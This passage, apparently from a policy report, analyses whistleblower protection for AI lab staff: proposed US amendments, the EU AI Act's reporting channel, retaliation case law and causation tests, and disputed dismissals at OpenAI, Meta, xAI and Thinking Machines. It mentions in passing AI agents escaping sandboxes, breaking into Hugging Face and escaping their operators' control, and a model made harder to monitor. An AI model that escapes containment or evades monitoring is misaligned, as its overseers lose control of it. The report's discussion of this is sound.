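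In July 2026 two organisations that support the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposed a long list of amendments. The most important may be a change to the bill's definition of danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The whistleblower would therefore have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A lab whose model had escaped its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts could add one more alarm and argue that it had responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

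The idea behind the wording has some merit, because safety teams routinely find dangerous behaviour in models as part of their job, and a regulator has little use for reports about problems a lab is already fixing. But the regulator should consider the company's response when deciding what to do about the report. If the employee's protection depends on that response, the employee has to predict how a court will judge measures they may know little about.

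Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, the bill would not protect an employee who reported only that a lab had broken SB 53, although California law would. Other amendments would protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. A company could not retaliate through someone's visa status, and compensation would explicitly include equity. If a company punished an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume the report was the reason unless the company proved otherwise. Employees could go public if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

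The bill contains no fines. The proposed maximum fine for a company is 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, and individuals who knowingly retaliate would face criminal penalties. A lab with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation, which is 5,000 times California's maximum. A fine that large might be hard to get through Congress, but it would be large enough for a lab to notice.

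### The EU's AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The European Union has addressed the gap mainly by making more dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies that release the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale risks to public health or safety, for example). They must also secure these models adequately and report serious incidents. A lab that knows its model escapes its sandbox and does nothing may therefore be breaking the law, even though no rule mentions sandboxes.

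Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected an employee who reported such a breach only if it also fell within one of the directive's existing fields.

Employees can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted online tool for reports, which employees can submit in any official EU language, with or without documents, and without giving their names. The AI Office can then use a secure inbox to send them updates and ask questions, such as what an unfamiliar project name means. Regulators often cannot ask such questions when a tip is anonymous. Under the directive, a report to an EU body gets the same protection as one to a national authority.

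Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to follow up by demanding documents, evaluating models and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The researcher could therefore tell the office which evaluation report to ask for, without copying it.

Some people who can use the tool are not protected by the directive. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but a California court would not apply the directive if the lab then dismissed them. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU, and the AI Office is not among the regulators on Britain's official list. The AI Act also focuses on models that companies place on the European market. It is disputed how far the Act applies to models that a lab only uses internally, and insiders may have the most to report about those models.

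### Contractors, evaluators and former staff

The laws differ most in how they treat people who are not current employees. In the table, "outside evaluators" are employed by a separate organisation that tests a lab's models, and the last column covers reports people make after leaving the lab.

| Law | Employees | Contractors | Outside evaluators | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reports of danger | Only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No | No | Not mentioned |
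| California, section 1102.5 | All, for violations of law | No | No | Unclear |
| New York's general law | All | Yes, individuals | Probably not | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | All | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU directive with the AI Act | All | Yes | Yes, if their employer is the lab's contractor or supplier | Yes |

The gap in protection for outside evaluators is the hardest to justify. An evaluator may see that a lab published only its best results, or released a model after tests revealed serious risks. Evaluators often work under an unpaid partnership between their own employer and the lab, so they are neither the lab's employees nor its contractors. If the lab objected to a report, it could end the partnership, and the evaluator's employer might then dismiss the person who made the report.

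Gitau and colleagues propose extending whistleblower protection to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract. American law already protects some workers outside the company or agency concerned. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors, and a 2013 law protects staff of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing.

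### California's complaint against OpenAI

Under SB 53, companies assess their own risks and the state is supposed to check what they report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. But the law gives the state no routine way to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

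A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 illustrates how hard checking from outside can be. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena (a legally binding demand for information) on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

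The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the filing, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

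No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. The company said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to.

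If the allegations are true, an employee could have helped the state a great deal. Investigators who know only that there were more than 80 incidents have to ask for everything, and a company can fairly object that such a request is too broad or exposes secrets. An insider could tell them which incidents were serious, what the internal reports are called and which team holds the logs. Investigators could then ask for specific documents, and the company would find it much harder to send blog posts instead.

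The case also shows the limits of relying on insiders. OpenAI provided the figure of more than 80 after the state began asking questions, so official investigations can uncover a good deal without a whistleblower. OpenAI also told the state that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. If that is right, perhaps nobody at the company could have reported the attack while it was happening. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, but an employee could have reported those signs only if someone had noticed them.

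The lawsuit might eventually widen protection for California's employees. If the court accepts that dangerous testing can be a public nuisance, a report about such testing could disclose a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 might then protect any employee who made the report, without SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people. This legal theory is untested, so an employee who relied on it now could lose their job.

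### Objections to broad coverage

Some people think SB 53's narrow coverage is sensible. The Institute for Law & AI, which criticises much of the law, accepts that staff responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports. A salesperson who overhears an alarming remark might mistake a routine test failure for an emergency. If thousands of people could report any danger they perceived, officials with little AI expertise might spend their time on misunderstandings and miss the serious cases.

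This is a good reason to require specific evidence, but a poor reason to restrict who can provide it. The salesperson would still need reasonable cause to believe the danger was real, and lunchtime gossip would rarely be enough. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to what people know. The engineer who maintains the sandbox may understand an escape from it better than the manager responsible for the safety report. A critic quoted by San Francisco Public Press complained that the law had been "winnowed down" to certain people in certain parts of a company and to certain catastrophic threats.

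Companies also worry about their secrets. Contractors may soon work for a rival, and each additional person with a right to disclose information is another possible leak. San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including a few funded by AI firms, warn that too much mandatory transparency could put companies at a competitive disadvantage. The whistleblower laws limit this risk by protecting reports mainly to officials and managers. None of them would protect a contractor who gave training code to a competitor. The concern applies more strongly to the proposal to protect public disclosure, because competitors could also see what was disclosed.

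A more difficult objection is that protecting outside evaluators could leave people outside the labs knowing less than before, because evaluators' access is mostly voluntary. If evaluators gained a legal right to report what they saw, a lab worried about disclosure might invite fewer of them, show them less or choose organisations it expected to be discreet. Labs would still have a reason to invite evaluators, because customers and governments put more trust in results that someone else has checked, but that reason is weakest when a lab expects the results to be bad.

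Legislators could avoid this problem by making some outside access compulsory. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. A lab will be able to choose its auditor but will have to hire one, so protecting auditors who report to the state would be much less likely to lead labs to cut off outside access.

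## Retaliation and legitimate discipline: the legal tests

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which means punishing an employee for a protected disclosure or other protected conduct. A lab can still lawfully dismiss a whistleblower for stealing code or doing poor work, even a month after a clearly protected report. Many disputes therefore depend on why the employer acted.

### The four parts of a retaliation claim

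The employee normally has to prove that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then harmed them, and that the protected conduct led to the harm. What counts as protected conduct depends on the statute.

An employer can meet the knowledge requirement for retaliation by correctly guessing who complained. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes Menendez, a finance employee at Halliburton who complained to the company and the SEC about its accounting. When the SEC told Halliburton to keep certain documents, the company inferred that Menendez had reported it. Halliburton named him in an e-mail to the colleagues he had in effect accused of fraud, and they generally refused to work with him.

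His case also shows that harm can fall well short of dismissal. According to Troutman Pepper's *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality Required Under SOX*, an administrative judge found that Menendez had suffered no adverse action, but the department's review board disagreed. A federal appeals court upheld the board's decision in 2014. The SEC and the company's audit committee had found no merit in his complaints, but that did not affect the outcome.

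An employer can be liable for retaliation even if the person who made the final decision did not know about the report. At Lockheed Martin, a communications director reported a vice president for misusing company funds. She later lost her title and her office, partly through decisions by new managers who had never heard of the complaint. An appeals court accepted that the vice president's biased accounts of the director's work had influenced their opinion of her. A lab therefore does not automatically avoid liability by leaving a dismissal to a senior executive who knows nothing of the report.

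### Two tests of causation

Under one test, known as but-for causation, a dismissal is retaliatory if the employee would have kept the job had they not made the report. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court adopted this test for retaliation claims by employees who had complained of discrimination. The report need not be the only reason. If a lab dismisses a researcher over both a missed deadline and a report, the report is a but-for cause only if the lab would not have dismissed the researcher for the deadline alone. Otherwise the researcher loses, even if the managers also resented the report.

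Managers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing, so courts applying this test often use a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee presents evidence that suggests retaliation, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext that hides the real one.

Under the other test, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision even if other causes mattered more. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway. This standard is higher than the usual civil one, a probability just over 50%, but lower than the criminal one.

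The employer's defence involves much the same question as the but-for test. The main difference is that the employer bears the burden of proof and must meet a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for clients of the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their strategies. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing him despite a recent strong review, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). UBS dismissed Murray about a month after he complained a second time. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the contributing-factor test, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

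The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It took the phrase to mean something like hostility and held that an employer breaks the law if it treats a whistleblower worse because of a report, even if it bears no ill will. A lab therefore cannot defend itself by showing that managers liked the researcher they dismissed and only wanted to restore calm after a divisive complaint.

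The Court said that an employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. It was answering UBS's warning that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary decisions.

Murray then lost his verdict again in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Two of the three appeal judges held that this was too broad, because the report must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affects how the dismissal happens, but may not help cause it.

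Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025). The appeals court for California has used the broader wording, so a Sarbanes-Oxley claim may be slightly easier to prove in San Francisco than in New York.

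### *Lawson v. PPG*

Wallen Lawson sold paint for the manufacturer PPG through Lowe's stores in southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually ordered the practice to stop, but the supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing Lawson for missing performance goals, and PPG dismissed him.

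Lawson had missed sales targets. A federal trial court used the three-step method and ruled against him because he had too little evidence that the missed targets were a pretext. The appeals court asked the California Supreme Court which test applied to section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously chose the contributing-factor test, which the legislature had put in section 1102.6 in 2003. An employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason is genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed to the decision. PPG objected that too many weak claims would reach trial. The court replied that employers can still raise their defence before trial and that anyone who thinks the test too generous should ask the legislature to change it.

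### Which test applies under which law

SB 53, California's law for AI developers, uses the same test for reports of catastrophic danger, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Other laws that AI lab employees might rely on differ a good deal.

| Law | What the employee must show about the cause | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Contributing factor | Same decision anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
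| California, section 1102.5 | Contributing factor | The same |
| SB 53, reports of danger | Contributing factor | The same |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal staff) | Contributing factor, which knowledge and close timing can establish | The same |
| Dodd-Frank | Generally but-for cause | A legitimate reason, which the employee can attack as pretext |
| New York's general law | Punishment "because" of the report, usually with the three-step method | A legitimate reason |
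| Section 7 | Motivating factor | Same decision anyway, more likely than not |
| EU directive | Only that they reported and suffered harm | That it had properly justified grounds |
| UK law, dismissal | The report was the only or main reason | Usually, what its real reason was |

Dodd-Frank provides double back pay, but its causation test is harder for employees to meet. The EU directive's test is the most favourable to employees because it presumes a link between the employee's report and the employer's action.

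### Signs of pretext

Under the contributing-factor test, employees do not have to prove pretext, but evidence of pretext still helps them. It suggests that the report contributed to the employer's decision and weakens the employer's claim that it would have done the same without the report.

Courts pay close attention to timing. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a short gap between the report and the punishment can be enough to show a contributing factor, according to the Department of Labor. The California Code presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including reports under section 1102.5. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* explains that the employer can rebut the presumption by showing a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Requiring the employee to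 prove pretext is hard to reconcile with *Lawson*, at least for claims under section 1102.5.

An employer can answer suspicious timing by showing that the problem came before the report. One senior auditor was dismissed six months after she sent her company's president a memo about improper practices, and she lost her case because her poor performance predated the memo. Another event may also explain the timing. Charter Communications cut its whole technical auditing department and about 25 other jobs during a revenue shortfall. A court doubted that it had done so to hide retaliation against one auditor, though one judge thought a jury should decide. A long gap between the report and the employer's action also helps the employer, and 20 months was enough in one case. But waiting may not work, because the court in the Lockheed case measured the gap from the report to the start of the mistreatment,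 not to the director's departure.

Changes in the employer's explanation also count against it. If a lab tells a researcher in April that it is cutting the team, then tells a court in October that the researcher mishandled files, a jury may conclude that neither reason is true. The lab can reply that both reasons were true and its first explanation was brief. This reply is much stronger if managers discussed the files in messages before April.

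Unequal treatment is often the most useful evidence for staff accused of breaking security rules. Suppose 40 employees emailed internal files home over two years, and the lab sent 39 of them a reminder but dismissed the one who had complained about a safety test. The lab would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the whistleblower had sent a far more sensitive file or ignored an earlier warning. Since the lab holds the disciplinary records, the employee may need a court order to find out how it treated the other 39.

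Employers also arouse suspicion when they enforce a rule for the first time against a whistleblower. Janie Young, a chief of staff at US Customs and Border Protection, filed complaints about her commander in May 2016. That August he reported her for representing management in the mediation of a colleague's discrimination complaint, which he considered a conflict of interest. The agency had no policy on who could represent management in mediations, and Young had checked with the responsible official beforehand. The investigation led to a 15-day suspension. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, overturned it in *Young v. Department of Homeland Security* (2024).

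A lab can answer this kind of evidence with a written rule that staff had acknowledged and a good reason for enforcing it now, such as a recent theft. It should also be able to show that it has since applied the rule to people who never complained.

### A device review twelve days after a report

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a California lab discovers that a model that escaped its sandbox is writing code for the company's servers. This breaks the lab's published safety framework, which the lab has told investors it follows. On 2 March the engineer reports this to the SEC and to a manager. On 14 March the manager asks the security team to review the engineer's laptop. The review finds that fourteen months earlier the engineer emailed a confidential design document home, against the lab's file rules. On 20 April the lab dismisses the engineer for that breach.

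The report is probably protected, the manager knew of it, and dismissal is plainly harmful. The remaining question is whether the report led to the dismissal. The breach is real, so the lab has not invented its reason, but the engineer argues that nobody would have looked for the breach without the report.

Suppose the manager's request mentions both the report and a genuine alert about a large download that turned out to be harmless. The report then contributed to the review. According to its records, the lab reviewed laptops after 10 of the last 15 similar alerts and dismissed 9 of the 10 people it found to have broken the file rules in this way. If those rates are a fair guide, the chance that the lab would have dismissed the engineer without the report is 10/15 × 9/10, or 60%.

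If a jury hears both claims in one trial and finds a 60% chance that the lab would have fired the engineer even without the whistleblowing, the engineer should win under section 1102.5 and lose under Dodd-Frank. On the section 1102.5 claim, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway, and 60% is not enough. On the Dodd-Frank claim, the engineer must prove that they would probably have kept the job, and they have shown only a 40% chance.

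| Chance of dismissal without the report | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Engineer wins | Engineer wins |
| 60% | Lab wins | Engineer wins |
| 90% | Lab wins | Lab wins |

Courts do not calculate like this, and they have set no percentage for clear and convincing evidence, though lawyers often put it at around 75%. The figures show where the two tests give different results. But the engineer should win under either test if the lab had no alert and had never reviewed a laptop on such weak grounds, and the lab should win under either if it could prove that it had picked the engineer for a random check on 20 February.

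The 60% figure also depends on starting the analysis with the decision to open the review. The lab would rather start with the breach, because it dismisses 90% of people who commit one.

The reasoning in *Young* favours the engineer. When a manager who is the subject of a complaint starts an investigation, the Merit Systems Protection Board looks at the evidence the manager had at the time and ignores what the investigation later found. It also considers the manager's motive and whether the manager has reported similar employees who were not whistleblowers. Even if a fair investigation uncovers real misconduct, the employer must still show that it would have acted without the complaint.

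The decision covers federal employees, and a private lab could cite *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016). A railway worker's injury report led to an inquiry, which revealed that he had taken railway ties from company property. A federal appeals court applying the contributing-factor test ruled for the railway because the report had only started the events that led to his punishment. The engineer would answer that the manager may have been responsible for the practice in the report, and that the railway had no comparable reason to punish its worker.

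The reasoning in *Young* could make the engineer's dismissal unlawful even if a retaliatory review found that the engineer had copied model weights. A court would be very reluctant to reinstate the engineer, but it might be able to find retaliation without ordering reinstatement. The Department of Labor describes a ruling that misconduct an employer discovers only after a dismissal can reduce what the employee recovers but cannot justify the dismissal. A judge might apply that rule here.

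### Whether opening the review is itself a harmful action

Opening an investigation into a federal employee does not usually count as a harmful action in itself, but it does if it significantly changes the person's duties or working conditions. When Congress revised the law in 2012, it left investigations off the list of forbidden actions because it feared discouraging routine inquiries. However, it allowed extra compensation for a retaliatory investigation if the employee also proves another claim.

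Private-sector employees may have a somewhat better argument. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers to dismiss, threaten or harass whistleblowers, and courts have asked whether an action would deter a reasonable employee from reporting. California courts tend to look for a material effect on the job. A confidential, one-day check of the engineer's laptop would probably meet neither test. The engineer would have a much stronger claim if the lab locked their accounts for three weeks, took them off the project and told the team why, especially after the Halliburton decision.

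If the security team copies the contents of an engineer's laptop overnight, finds nothing and tells nobody, the engineer probably has no claim, even if a manager ordered the review as revenge.

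## Dismissals over alleged leaking at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

When an AI developer dismisses someone for leaking, the public usually has only a short company statement, sometimes a reply from the employee, and news stories based on unnamed sources. A court hearing a dismissed employee's case could order the developer to produce its disciplinary records, but no court appears to have ruled on the best-known dismissals since 2024. The available evidence on several of them is consistent with either ordinary discipline or retaliation.

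### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Its source was one person with knowledge of the situation, and it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

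Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or important methods. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at the company, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning.

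OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later, after he had shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive first and that staff routinely shared such documents. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the company had already announced a goal of solving alignment within four years. An outsider could have guessed the planning date from that public goal, but the document would have confirmed the guess.

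Aschenbrenner also said that a lawyer interviewed him and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

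OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. The spokesperson also disputed his description of OpenAI's security.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns but disagree about whether this led to his dismissal. Neither side has published the warning, the shared document or a record of the dismissal meeting. Even less is known about Izmailov, who does not appear to have given a public account.

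Aschenbrenner's memo was a report to board members, who are proper recipients under California's general whistleblower law. But the law protects reports of legal violations, and no statute at the time clearly required an AI developer to guard its weights against foreign spies. An employee who wrote the same memo today would have a better claim if the lab had broken a security promise in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish.

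The outside researchers were not protected recipients, so OpenAI could lawfully have dismissed him for sharing the document if that was the real reason. The best evidence of the reason would be notes of the dismissal meeting. If they recorded the remark about the memo, and a court held that the memo was protected, OpenAI would have trouble denying that the memo contributed to the decision. Whether colleagues had sent similar documents to outsiders and kept their jobs would also be relevant. The questions about loyalty are harder to interpret, because they suggest that the inquiry went well beyond one document, but a company that suspects an insider of leaking has some reason to ask about that person's loyalties.

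### Meta's dismissal of about 20 employees

In February 2025 Meta told the technology news site The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to dismiss more. Its spokesperson said company policy forbids leaks "no matter the intent". Meta did not name the employees, and none seems to have replied in public.

In the preceding weeks, news outlets had published Meta's internal memos, its product plans and remarks by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a staff meeting. It isn't known which of the 20 supplied which story, how Meta identified them, or whether it wrongly suspected anyone.

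Nothing published suggests that any of the 20 employees Meta dismissed over alleged leaks had reported a crime or a danger, and the main American whistleblower statutes would not have protected a leak to the press anyway. Labour law might have protected some of them. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who talk to a reporter about job cuts on behalf of their colleagues, and one memo that leaked in January 2025 set out Meta's plan to cut about 5% of its staff as low performers. An employee who leaked a product plan would have no such argument. Meta's announcement covered all 20 dismissals in one sentence, without saying what each person disclosed or whether colleagues were involved, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Section 7 might have protected any of them.

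### xAI and Thinking Machines

The best-known dispute of this kind at xAI ended in a resignation. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer there, posted on X a personal ranking of AI models for coding that placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models. De Kraker said xAI told him that the post confirmed Grok 3's existence and that he had to delete it or lose his job. He refused and resigned, pointing out that Elon Musk had already discussed the model publicly. xAI does not appear to have given its own account of the dispute.

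The post was public, but the threat of dismissal is known only from De Kraker's account. Whistleblower law would hardly have helped him, because he had given an opinion about a product rather than reported wrongdoing. xAI's written messages to him would show whether it objected to the mention of Grok 3 or to the low ranking. If it objected to the mention, the company was applying a confidentiality rule very strictly. An objection to the ranking would look more like punishment for criticism.

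In January 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed its technology chief, Barret Zoph. Murati reportedly told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct" (Fortune, 2026). Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that sources close to the company alleged Zoph had shared confidential information with its rivals.

About an hour after Murati confirmed Zoph's departure, OpenAI announced that it was hiring him. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. By this account, Murati might have been reacting to his plans to leave. Nobody has published evidence of what he shared, if anything.

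No one has suggested that Zoph made a safety report, and whistleblower law never protects disclosures to a competitor. If Murati dismissed him because he planned to leave, that would not be retaliation under that law, though the public explanation would be misleading.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The fullest public record concerns three people who worked on safety at OpenAI: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Their report revealed more about the scale of the attack and the agents' misbehaviour. It described the investigation as "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment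 to safety* (2026), and many safety researchers asked for evaluators to get more access.

All three also cared about monitorability, meaning how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to preserve it. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly made this reasoning harder to monitor. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three.

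OpenAI said that day that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", Forlini reports. On 9 October it called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also gave NPR a memo, shared with staff on 7 October, in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or what each person did with it.

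### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were the source of the article about Astra. They say they had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies would accept. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

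Korbak said that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow the rules that existed at the time.

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. The letter says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sending them. He publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns, and predicted it would not because, he said, the reason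 it gave was a pretext.

Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's e-mail and that she had already asked the company to remove that access. According to the letter, her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. The letter says she told the executive within minutes and again asked the technical staff to remove her access.

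The letter also mentions a rumour among staff that the three had shared a memo written for the board. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

These explanations are detailed, and OpenAI could disprove several of them if they were false. For example, Wang's messages to the technical staff and the executive should still exist. But the letter relies partly on the three researchers' judgement of what their jobs allowed. An employee can sincerely believe a document is harmless once the names and figures are removed, while the company thinks the basic idea was the secret.

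OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence against it. A company may reasonably withhold them because they would reveal the secret it is trying to protect, or because its lawyers expect a lawsuit. The three reasons given to the researchers also fit OpenAI's general description better than they first appear to. Nolan quotes the company as saying that the researchers broke its policies on "accessing and handling" information, which could cover both Wang's e-mail access and the others' outside contacts.

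### The request to unlock personal phones

The Wall Street Journal published more details on 22 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells the story, OpenAI treated the Astra article as a possible leak and tried to find its source. In September its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

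The security team found that some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company's public statement on 9 October had not mentioned Signal.

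If the report is accurate, OpenAI set out to find who had spoken to a journalist and ended up dismissing three people over other conduct. OpenAI has not publicly said that any of them was the journalist's source. The security team may have come across serious breaches while looking for the source, as investigators often do. It may also have chosen whose phones to examine partly because these three had argued for monitorability inside the company and so seemed to have a motive to leak.

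The list of people the security team questioned would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose 60 people knew about Astra's design. If the team asked all 60 to unlock their phones, it chose them by access, and the dismissals look more like discipline. If it asked only the three who had complained about models becoming harder to monitor, their lawyers would have a good argument that the complaints led to the search. The team might answer that it had other evidence against them, such as a log showing who had opened a particular file that week.

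Disappearing messages are weak evidence of intent, but they make it harder for either side to prove what the conversations contained. Under California's rule on personal content, whether the request was lawful would depend on what OpenAI already knew about each person.

Even the subject of the alleged leak is uncertain. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while later accounts refer to model designs. Both may be right, or one may be loosely worded. The difference matters because METR and Redwood would have needed to know something about the infrastructure to investigate the break-in, but not necessarily how OpenAI designed Astra.

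### Did the three make a protected report?

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that the dismissals might still have been wrong, and that he would wait until more was known.

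On the known facts, Bullock is probably right about the outside contacts. METR, Redwood and Greenblatt are neither regulators nor OpenAI managers, and the three dismissed employees do not claim they were reporting OpenAI to anyone. They say they were doing their jobs. If so, their conversations were not leaks, and they did not need whistleblower law to justify them. But an at-will employer can generally dismiss someone even over authorised conversations, however unfair that would be.

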